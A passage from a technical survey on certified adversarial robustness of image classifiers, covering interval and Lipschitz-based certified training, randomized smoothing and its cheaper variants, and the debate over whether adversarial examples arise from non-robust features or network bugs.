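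Training with linear relaxations has given worse results than training with intervals, even though linear relaxations give tighter bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites Jovanović and colleagues, who attribute this to the training loss, which tighter relaxations make discontinuous and harder to minimise. A verifier's precision is therefore a poor guide to how well it works in training.

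Recent methods instead reduce the penalty by mixing intervals with attacks. SABR propagates a small box centred on a point found by projected gradient descent, rather than the whole allowed range. MTL-IBP uses a weighted average of the interval loss and the loss on attacked images. Melis and colleagues replace the attack term with one that trains the network to match, on an attacked image, the output of a second, adversarially trained network on the unaltered image. These losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss, but the final certificates are still valid because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

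All these methods have settings that trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, so it is easy to compare them unfairly. Kaulen and colleagues searched automatically for the settings that gave each method its best combinations of the two. Many of the configurations they found beat published ones on both measures, and once every method was well tuned, the progress of recent years looked smaller than originally reported, especially at larger budgets. SABR tended to do best when high ordinary accuracy was the priority, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy was. *CTBENCH* (2024) had already reported that much of the advantage of newer algorithms disappears when older ones are tuned equally carefully.

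### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest deterministic l2 figures. Its networks use orthogonal matrices throughout and replace convolutions with shifts of the image, which made it possible to train models with up to two billion parameters. For l-infinity budgets, *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) collects results for interval-based methods, including SABR and the related method STAPS.

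| Dataset | Norm and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 72/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 108/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 2/255 | STAPS | 79.8% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | SABR | 52.0% | 35.3% |
| ImageNet | l2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
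| ImageNet | l2, 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The two l-infinity rows are probably somewhat out of date, since Kaulen et al. and Melis et al. both reported new best results for interval-based training in 2026.

The radii are small. An l2 change of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, would alter each value by about two-thirds of a brightness level out of 255. An l-infinity budget of 2/255 allows changes with an l2 length of up to 111/255, so a certificate at an l2 radius of 36/255 does not cover all of them. The 2025 paper's network, BRONet, had a certified accuracy of 70.6% at that l2 radius. Its accuracy under l-infinity attacks was 68.8% at 2/255 and 21.0% at 8/255.

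The CIFAR-10 results for LipNeXt also depend on extra training images from a generative model. Without them, the best certified accuracy at 36/255 was 73.2%, with an ordinary accuracy of 85.0%, and an even larger network had lower certified accuracy. BRONet reached 78.3% with generated images. On ImageNet, LipNeXt used no generated images. At 36/255, its two-billion-parameter model was only half a percentage point ahead of a BRONet model that had 86 million parameters and was trained with generated images. The improvement at radius 1 was larger, from 14.2% for an earlier model to 22.4%. Hu and colleagues got the two ImageNet results from separate networks, each trained for one radius.

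These certificates are proofs about networks that compute with real numbers, but computers round. Brau and colleagues caution that because LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic in training, the validity of its Lipschitz constant depends on rounding throughout the process. Rounding also matters after training. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, constructed counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified certifier that used exact arithmetic. The certificates failed because the network still rounded its own calculations.

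### Proposed limits on certified accuracy

Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks exceed 95% accuracy, so certified training still lowers accuracy considerably at all but the smallest radii. Some researchers have looked for reasons part of this loss might be unavoidable.

Leino's argument concerns corners in the decision boundary. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its scores are linear within each of many flat-sided regions. A Lipschitz certificate at radius ε covers the inputs whose score exceeds L × ε, so the edge of the certified set is also made of flat pieces. But the points exactly ε from a corner form an arc. Take the score max(x₁, x₂), which has L = 1, and let a positive score mean class A. At the point (0.9, 0.9), the certified radius is 0.9, but the nearest point of the other class is the corner at (0, 0), 1.27 away.

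The mismatch grows with the number of dimensions that meet at the corner. No point in the cube of side ε next to the corner can be certified at radius ε. In two dimensions, 79% of the cube lies within ε of the other class. In ten dimensions only about 0.25% does, so nearly every point in the cube is robust but has no certificate. Leino proves that any method whose certified sets have flat sides must miss robust inputs on some piecewise-linear networks. Exact methods avoid this limit but take exponential time.

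The same paper shows that the limit comes from the score rather than the boundary, which many scores can share. If the score near the corner were √(x₁² + x₂²) wherever both coordinates are positive, it would equal the distance to the other class, L would still be 1, and the certificate would be exact. Leino proves that such a score exists for every boundary that a Lipschitz function can produce. Mangal and colleagues conclude that accuracy, robustness and computationally efficient certification are compatible in principle if images of different classes are at least 2ε apart.

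They also admit that such a function may be hard to learn even though it exists. A piecewise-linear network needs more units to approximate the curved score than to represent the boundary alone. Leino worries that this extra capacity could harm generalisation and recommends smooth activation functions instead. Hu and colleagues' results fit the view that capacity is a bottleneck. On 400 ImageNet classes at an l2 radius of 1, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. However, a larger network can also learn a better boundary, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from a better-shaped score.

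The other proposed limit is uncertainty in the labels. A blurred photograph might show either a cat or a dog, so even the best classifier will get some such images wrong. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve under this uncertainty. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that robustness raises it, because a robust classifier must extend each image's label to the whole neighbourhood, where it may conflict with labels extended from other images. They use estimates of the class distributions to derive a ceiling of 67.49% on certified accuracy for CIFAR-10, compared with the 62.84% that researchers had achieved by 2023. The 62.84% figure is close to the results of SABR and STAPS at an l-infinity budget of 2/255, so the ceiling probably refers to that budget.

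Mangal and colleagues answer that no such collisions occur if the classes are at least 2ε apart, and they cite Yang and colleagues, who measured standard datasets and found this separation. A finite dataset can be well separated even if ambiguous images exist elsewhere in the distribution, so the measurements do not settle the question. But the ceiling is implausible at 2/255. A classifier can be robustly correct on every image that has a clear label and no differently labelled image within 2ε, so about a third of all images would have to fail this condition, even though the changes are barely visible and ordinary classifiers label more than 95% of the images correctly.

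Adversarial training is further evidence against the ceiling, which is meant to apply to every classifier, however it was trained. According to Brau and colleagues, the best adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 is 74% accurate under attack. The usual budget for that benchmark is 8/255 in the l-infinity norm, and the ceiling should be even lower at that budget. The ceiling could still be correct if the attacks missed adversarial examples for at least 6% of the images, but an error in the estimated class distributions seems more likely.

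## Certifying a classifier by averaging over random noise

Randomized smoothing certifies a classifier without examining its weights. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent answer. If that answer has a large enough majority, a theorem converts the majority into a certified radius. The network with two cancelling neurons always answers A, so smoothing gives it the same radius whatever weights the neurons have, and even if they are deleted.

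The smoothed classifier returns the class that the original network, called the base classifier, is most likely to choose when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every input coordinate. According to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), the first certified radii for such classifiers came from differential privacy, which limits how much a random computation reveals about any one record. These radii were valid but smaller than necessary. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the largest radius that can be certified using only the probabilities of the base classifier's answers under noise.

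### The smoothing theorem

Let p_A be the probability of the most likely answer under noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every l2 change shorter than:

certified radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

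With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A, so the formula reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The proof for two classes starts with a change δ of length r, which moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. We know only that the base classifier gives A probability p_A around x, so we have to assume the labelling that makes A as unlikely as possible around x + δ. To construct it, we sort all points by the ratio of their probability density under the shifted noise to their density under the original noise. Starting with the lowest ratios, we label points A until their total probability under the original noise reaches p_A. Any other labelling with the same p_A swaps some of these points for points with a higher ratio, which makes A more likely after the shift. This result is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the best test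 between two hypotheses.

For Gaussian noise, the ratio at a point depends only on how far the point lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst labelling therefore assigns A to a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ and lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. After a shift of length r towards the boundary, A has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). In the example, the boundary is 1.16 away. A shift of length 0.5 can lower A's probability to 0.91, a shift of 1 can lower it to 0.63, and a shift of 1.16 can lower it to 0.5, at which point A no longer wins. With more classes, the same argument limits how fast the runner-up's probability can rise, and the two bounds meet at the radius in the theorem. The result is also a Lipschitz bound, because Φ⁻¹ of each smoothed probability is 1/σ-Lipschitz for any base classifier, as Brau and colleagues explain.

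The half-space is a possible base classifier, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone. For linear classifiers, the certified radius equals the distance to the boundary. The earlier linear example had a score of 8 and a weight vector of norm 5, so its distance to the boundary was 8/5 = 1.6. Noise with σ = 0.5 gives the score a standard deviation of 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The score stays positive with probability Φ(8/2.5) = Φ(3.2) = 0.9993, and the certified radius is 0.5 × 3.2 = 1.6.

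### Estimating the probabilities

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the theorem concerns exact probabilities. Nobody can compute these for a neural network, so Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter estimate them as follows.

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most frequent answer, A, as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive the answer A.
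3. From this count, compute a lower bound on p_A that is wrong with probability at most 0.001.
4. If the bound exceeds 0.5, return A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

If the classifier answers A for 99,000 of the 100,000 copies, the lower bound is about 0.989 and the radius is 1.145, slightly below the 1.163 for a known probability of 0.99. With 990 out of 1,000 copies, the radius would be only 0.99.

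Sampling also limits the certified radius. Even if all n copies get the same answer, the best lower bound on p_A is 0.001^(1/n). For n = 100,000 this bound is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, so no certified radius can exceed about 3.8σ. The network with two cancelling neurons has an unlimited exact radius, but at σ = 0.5 its certified radius is only 1.9. Raising the limit to 5σ would take about 24 million samples.

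In published results, the share of certified images drops suddenly at the ceiling. On MNIST with σ = 0.25, where the ceiling is 0.95, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that the SmoothMix method certified 96.9% of the images at radius 0.75 and none at radius 1. A larger σ raises the ceiling but destroys more of the image. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and 12% at radius 3 with σ = 1. The first classifier's ordinary accuracy was 67%, and the second's was 44%.

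Certification took 110 seconds per ImageNet image on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Prediction without a radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 samples, but the classifier then abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this by making a change slightly shorter than the certified radius. Such a change may leave A only just ahead, and the classifier will then usually abstain.

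The theorem applies to any base classifier, but one that fails under noise gets no useful radius. Ordinary networks fail because they were not trained on such noisy images. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers with σ = 0.5. The smoothed classifiers correctly classified 8.4% of images with a positive radius after ordinary training, and 63.4% after training on noisy images.

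Another remedy is to put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier and treat the two together as the base classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) follows a design by Carlini and colleagues that combines a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, with a classifier that is 88.6% accurate on unaltered ImageNet images. In these experiments, denoising in several steps instead of one injected additional random noise and lowered ordinary accuracy.

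### What the theorem covers

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so it does not hold if someone deploys the base network alone to save time. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 28, so practically no noisy copy lands near the original. If someone altered the base network to misclassify the image and everything within a distance of 1, the answer probabilities would not measurably change, and the smoothed classifier would keep its certified radius of 1.16.

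The theorem also uses nothing about the base network except its answer probabilities, so any two networks with the same probabilities around an input get the same radius, even if their weights and architectures differ. This makes it possible to certify very large networks, or networks that users can only query over the internet, but it limits what we can learn from the radius about the computation inside.

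Gaussian smoothing certifies l2 changes, and the l2 radii correspond to small l-infinity radii. Changing all d coordinates by ε gives an l2 length of ε√d, so an l2 radius R guarantees an l-infinity radius of only R/√d. For the radius of 1.16:

| Images | Coordinates | Guaranteed l-infinity radius |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 5.4/255 |
| ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 0.8/255 |

On ImageNet, the certificate does not even cover a change of one brightness level to every value.

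Cohen and colleagues address a related concern, that larger images tolerate more noise. If an image has four times as many pixels along each side, averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels divides the noise by 4, so σ and the certified l2 radius can both be four times as large. But √d also grows by a factor of 4, so the l-infinity radius stays the same. Other noise distributions suit other norms. Uniform noise, for example, can be used to certify robustness in the l1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. Lin and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 59.4% for uniform noise on CIFAR-10 at an l1 radius of 1.

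### Tighter radii

The sampling procedure replaces p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, so it certifies nothing when p_A is below 0.5. With p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.1, the full formula would give a radius of about 0.5σ, but using it requires bounds that hold simultaneously for all classes. The standard method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted failure probability among the classes. This leaves one in a million for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and makes every bound looser.

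In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) first draw a small sample and use it to merge the unlikely classes into one group, which typically leaves three to five groups to share the failure probability. The guarantee remains valid, and on ImageNet the method had the advantages of both the 1 − p_A shortcut at small radii and the full formula at large radii. They also report that earlier work by Voráček and Hein divided the failure probability incorrectly, and they give a counterexample.

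Their second proposal uses information about the base network's smoothness. The standard smoothing radius is the best possible when only the answer probabilities are known. A base network whose output changes slowly cannot resemble the worst-case half-space, so a proven local Lipschitz constant would justify a larger radius. For a ResNet-110 trained on noisy images, the product of the layer norms, which is an upper bound on this constant, was about 10 billion, while a gradient search found a local constant of 19. The search can miss the steepest place, so 19 is not a guaranteed upper bound, and the researchers call the resulting radius an approximation. Accuracy calculated with this radius is closer to the accuracy they measured under attack, which suggests that the standard radius underestimates robustness partly because it ignores the smoothness of the base network.

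The Neyman-Pearson argument also extends to attackers who change text and an image together. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that one cannot simply combine a text certificate with an image certificate. If a permitted text change lowers A's probability from 0.99 to 0.6, the text certificate still holds, but at σ = 0.5 the Gaussian theorem then guarantees an image radius of only 0.13, compared with 1.16 for the original text. The paper's method instead sorts text-image pairs by a joint probability ratio and finds the single threshold that defines the worst case.

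Smoothing can also be applied to filters that must flag unsafe combinations of text and image. The filter can flag an input when the smoothed probability of "unsafe" exceeds a threshold τ well below 0.5. For an attack on the image alone, the certified radius is then σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)), where p is that probability on the original input. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the radius from 1.16 to 1.80, but it also makes the filter flag more harmless inputs.

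### Cheaper certification

Some methods save time without weakening the guarantee. Voráček's method uses confidence bounds that remain valid throughout sampling, so it can stop as soon as the bound is good enough. In Lin and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, this method cut the time per image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds with almost no change in certified accuracy. Larger savings have so far required a weaker guarantee.

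In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the smoothed classifier's answer probabilities from the clean image. They compare its predictions with sampled bounds on a separate set of images to choose a safety margin. Subtracting this margin from a prediction gives a lower bound on p_A that holds for a chosen share of images. One pass through the surrogate replaces 10,000 noisy passes. On CIFAR-10, 70.3% of the images were classified correctly with a positive radius, compared with 70.9% for full sampling. Including the computation needed to prepare the surrogate, the method uses less computation than full sampling after roughly 50,000 to 100,000 images.

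In ordinary smoothing, the failure probability of 0.001 applies to each image separately and comes only from the random noise. RRISE's failure probability is an average over images like those used for calibration, so the failures may all occur on one kind of image. The main comparison allowed both methods a failure probability of 0.25, although Park and colleagues also tested RRISE at levels down to 0.01.

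A second weakness is that the certificate covers the smoothed classifier, while the predictions come from the surrogate. The two agree on a clean image whenever the certificate is valid. But an attacked image does not come from the calibration distribution, so the surrogate's prediction may differ from the smoothed classifier's, and the surrogate may even assign a positive radius to a wrong prediction.

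*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) covers attacked images. Its method, ProxC, runs the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled calibration images, then sets a confidence threshold that few images without a certificate would pass. At test time, it approves an answer if the classifier's confidence on a single noisy copy of the image exceeds the threshold. Certifying an ImageNet image takes one pass through the classifier instead of 1,950. Including the vote that determines the answer, the total is 51 passes instead of 2,000. At a radius of 0.14, certified accuracy fell from 56.1% to 48.5%.

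The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over images. For at most 5% of images, the method approves an answer that an attack has changed. Because it approved 56% of the images in this experiment, up to 9% of the approvals could be wrong without violating the guarantee. The rate can exceed 5% for particular classes, and the guarantee does not cover an attacker who chooses which images to submit.

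The method also needs more calibration images at larger radii. To allow for an attack of length r, it must limit the rate of wrong approvals on the calibration images to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). With σ = 0.5, this limit is 2.7% at a radius of 0.14, 0.4% at 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75. 500 calibration images are too few to establish a rate as low as 0.08%, which is why the basic version certified nothing at 0.75.

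Lin and colleagues' Laplace-Bridged Smoothing has a more serious problem. It replaces the network's feature layers with a linear approximation around the clean image and uses this to derive a Gaussian distribution of the class scores. It then approximates the distribution of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities, and samples from the Dirichlet instead of running the network again. The method took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. On a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, certification with a smaller network took 1.4 seconds instead of 691.

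The confidence bound accounts only for error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution. A further theorem bounds the error of the Dirichlet approximation when the scores vary little, but no result bounds the error of the linear approximation. Lin and colleagues justify the linear approximation for small noise, but noise of length 28 is not small.

Their own results suggest that the certificates are wrong. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, the method certified 75.2% of the images at radius 1 with σ = 0.5. By the smoothing theorem, each of these certificates requires the correct class to have a probability of at least 97.7% under noise. Direct sampling of the same kind of network found a probability above 50% for only 8.4% of the images. The method therefore cannot be bounding the true smoothed classifier's probabilities for most of the images it certifies.

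### Smoothed certified accuracies

Recent ImageNet results with full sampling are only slightly better than those of 2019:

| Base classifier | σ | Samples | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (Cohen and colleagues, 2019) | 0.25 and 0.5 | 100,000 | 49% | 37% |
| ResNet-50 (Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) | 0.5 | 2,000 | 47.6% | – |
| Denoiser and transformer (Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) | 0.5 | 10,000 | 51.6% | – |
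| Ensemble of noise-trained networks (Lin and colleagues, 2026) | 0.5 | 100,000 | 50.1% | 39.6% |

Researchers ran the 2026 figures as baselines for their own methods, at a single noise level, so they probably understate what smoothing can achieve. Lin and colleagues also list 58.9% and 50.1% for UCAN, a 2025 method with asymmetric noise. If the noise is weaker on some pixels than on others, the certified region is an ellipsoid, and the weakest noise limits the size of the largest ball inside it. Such figures are comparable with the others only if the stated radius is the radius of that ball.

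On ImageNet, smoothing certifies considerably more images than deterministic methods do. At a radius of 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues certified 56.1% of images with a smoothed ResNet-50, compared with 41.2% for LipNeXt. At radius 1, the ensemble certified 39.6% and LipNeXt 22.4%. This is probably because the base classifier can be any large network, with no constraint on its weights. However, smoothing requires thousands of passes per image, and there is a small chance that a certificate is wrong.

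On CIFAR-10 the order is reversed, at least at small radii. LipNeXt certified 68.6% at a radius of 0.28, while the ensemble in Lin and colleagues' comparison certified 60.1% at 0.25. The comparison favours LipNeXt because it trained on extra generated images and the ensemble used more noise than is ideal for such a small radius.

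## Explanations from the data and from training

Certified radii do not explain why ordinary training puts the decision boundary so close to most images, in directions that separately trained networks partly share. Two possible causes are the training data and gradient descent.

### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that image datasets contain patterns that people do not notice but that predict the correct label on new images. A network trained only for accuracy will use these patterns, and an attacker can then change its answer by reversing them with a small perturbation.

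They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. A useful feature is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker changes each input in the worst way the budget allows, and non-robust if the average becomes negative.

Suppose inputs have two coordinates. In class +1, the first has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. In class −1, the means are −1 and −0.1, with the same standard deviations. The first coordinate alone classifies 84% of inputs correctly, and the second alone 98%. The second is more useful, but an l2 change of 0.2 can move its mean from 0.1 to −0.1, so it is non-robust at that budget. The same change lowers the first coordinate's mean only from 1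 to 0.8.

The most accurate classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. It is 98.7% accurate, but a typical input has a score of 5 and lies only 5/40 = 0.125 from the boundary.

Ilyas and colleagues prove three theorems about data of this kind. They assume two Gaussian classes with opposite means and the same covariance, and a learner that fits the Gaussians by maximum likelihood. In the first theorem, the attacker is penalized for the l2 length of the change. For a given total variance, the extra loss from attacks is smallest when the variance is the same in every direction. The second theorem shows that, for small budgets and a slightly simplified attacker, adversarial training learns the correct means but overestimates the variances, and the low variances grow by the largest factor. In the example, setting λ = 10 in their formula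 changes the weights from 1 and 40 to 0.84 and 0.85. The typical distance to the boundary rises from 0.125 to 0.77, and accuracy falls from 98.7% to 86%. The third theorem shows that adversarial training reduces the largest possible angle between the classifier's gradient and the line joining the class means. In the example, the angle falls from 83 to 40 degrees.

### Training on robust features alone

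If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, ordinary training on images without them should produce a more robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove these features from CIFAR-10.

1. Train a network adversarially, so that it relies mainly on robust features.
2. For each training image, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
3. Adjust the starting image's pixels until its activations in the network's second-to-last layer match those of the first image.
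4. Give the result the first image's label.

Because the starting image is random, any feature that the adversarially trained network ignores should be unrelated to the label. As a control, they built a second dataset with an ordinary network in step 1. They then trained new networks on both datasets in the ordinary way and tested them on the original test images:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Under attack, l2 0.25 | Under attack, l2 0.5 |
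|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, control dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the data therefore gave the network some robustness, though far less than adversarial training did. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. Accuracy was 18.9% at an l2 budget of 0.5, close to the original result, and 12.4% at an l-infinity budget of 4/255, which permits l2 changes of up to 0.87.

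### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues used relabelling experiments to test whether non-robust features predict the correct label. They chose a target class for each CIFAR-10 training image, then used projected gradient descent to find a change, with an l2 norm of at most 0.5, that would make an ordinary network assign that class. They labelled each altered image with its target class, trained a new network on the altered images, and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

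The targets were random in one version, while in the other each image's target was the class after its own in the list, so all images of one class got the same wrong label. The researchers also used Restricted ImageNet, which sorts animal photographs into nine broad groups, with a budget of 3.

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
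| Shifted by one class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The two-coordinate example shows how training on shifted labels can produce correct answers. A typical input from class −1 is (−1, −0.1). An attack of length 0.2 changes it to roughly (−1, 0.1), which is labeled +1 in the new training set. In that set, a positive second coordinate still indicates class +1, but the first coordinate now indicates the wrong class. The best classifier for this training set has weights of about −1 and 40. It gives an unaltered input (1, 0.1) a score of −1 + 4 = 3, which correctly places it in class +1, and it classifies 91% of unaltered inputs correctly.

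With shifted labels, a network that relies on non-robust features would tend to give the true class of a clean image, while one that relies on robust features would tend to give the next class in the list. The CIFAR-10 network gave the true class for 43.7% of test images and the next class for 16.2%. When an adversarially trained network generated the altered images, these figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. Small changes rarely alter that network's answer, so the altered images carried little information about the target class.

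The same idea could explain why attacks designed for one network can also fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images altered using a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Attacks on the ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images.

### Could robust features explain the result?

A robust feature is another possible explanation for the random-label result. In the example, an attack of length 0.2 also moves the first coordinate, which is robust, by 0.005 towards the target class. With random labels, this shift is the only connection between that coordinate and the label. Given enough examples, a classifier that could use only the first coordinate might learn the correct sign from the shift, and would then classify 84% of clean inputs correctly.

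Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this on CIFAR-10 by training linear classifiers on ten provably robust linear features. The classifiers reached 23.5% accuracy with random labels but only 6.8% with shifted labels, which is below chance. Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, but that appears to be the Restricted ImageNet figure; the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they designed the shifted labels to rule out this explanation, since robust features then favour the wrong class. The 43.7% accuracy with shifted labels is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% with random labels.

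They also respond to Eric Wallace's suggestion that the new network merely copies the old one. The experiment works across architectures, so the new network cannot be copying weights. It could be copying features, but this would help it classify clean images only if those features predicted the correct labels, which is what the original paper claims.

### Adversarial examples without useful features

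Some adversarial examples contain useful features, as the relabelling experiments show, but others do not. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes a search for changes that would fool one CIFAR-10 network without affecting others trained on the same data. The attack minimises the sum of the target network's loss for the wrong class and the average loss of ten other networks for the true class. At an l-infinity budget of 8/255, it fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of the examples transferred to a newly trained network. Ordinary projected gradient descent succeeded 99.6% of the time, and 52.1% of its examples transferred.

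He then repeated the shifted-label experiment with both kinds of example:

| Attack used to build the training set | Answers with the true class | Answers with the next class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, l-infinity 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, l-infinity 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, l2 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, l2 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Networks trained on the non-transferring examples learned almost nothing about the true labels. The first row also weakens a point in the original authors' reply. They cite their 43.7% and 16.2% as evidence that networks can rely more on non-robust features than on robust ones, but with Nakkiran's l-infinity attack, networks relied more on the robust ones.

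Nakkiran also built a dataset that, he argues, has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each image is all white or all black, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1. But when he trained a network to fit 10,000 such images almost perfectly, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to alter its classification of nearly every test image. The network was robust after one pass through the data and lost its robustness as it fitted the wrong labels.

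Engstrom and colleagues accept these results. They argue that networks will remain vulnerable as long as they use non-robust features, even if flaws such as overfitting are fixed. They say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples come only from useful features or only from the dataset. They add that Nakkiran's non-transferring examples support their account of transfer.

The definition of a non-robust feature is harder to defend. Nakkiran observes that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data, such as a function that equals the feature on natural images and its negative elsewhere. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features under the formal definition, and the important question is which functions networks learn. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition is too broad. However, the relabelling experiments do not depend on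 it, because reversing a function only outside the data would not teach a new network to classify clean images.

### How common each kind is

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, try to measure how many adversarial examples rely on features of the data. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and average their outputs. They measure how far an attack moves this average and divide that distance by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the copies treat the change like a real change of class. A value near 0 means the attack exploits a flaw in one network, which they call an adversarial bug.

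The replication agrees with the earlier work. Training on relabelled images gave 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with shifted labels. When the altered images did not transfer, accuracy was only 11.3% and 7.8%, respectively. After a random crop, rotation or colour change of the kind used in training, 95% of ordinary adversarial examples were still classified as the target label, while 86% of non-transferring examples went back to the correct one.

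The following table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks with a value below 0.1:

| l-infinity budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Sharpness-aware training optimizes for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. It reduced the share of bugs at small budgets and raised accuracy under attack at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%. The average l2 change needed to alter the data features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. Sharpness-aware training therefore seems to remove bugs without making the learned features more robust.

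Nakkiran's attack found bugs for almost every image at 8/255, so the 0.2% in the table does not mean that bugs are rare at that budget. Projected gradient descent keeps lowering the loss until it has used all its steps, so it will usually alter useful features even where a bug would have been enough. The share of bugs also depends on the cutoff. At 1/255 under ordinary training, it is 64.3% with a cutoff of 0.1 and 23.1% with a cutoff of 0.01.

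The measure also assumes that copies of a network agree because of the data. The copies might instead share a weakness caused by their common architecture, or by learned features whose directions overlap in similar ways.

Crawford and colleagues also examined why the robust dataset gives so little robustness. In their replication, the network trained on it was 2.0% accurate at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Only 9.6% of successful attacks had a value below 0.1, so bugs were not the main reason. When they used the network's activations to build another dataset, the images resembled those of the non-robust control. They conclude that the robust dataset still contained non-robust features and that the network had learned them again during ordinary training.

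### Other ways of learning from images

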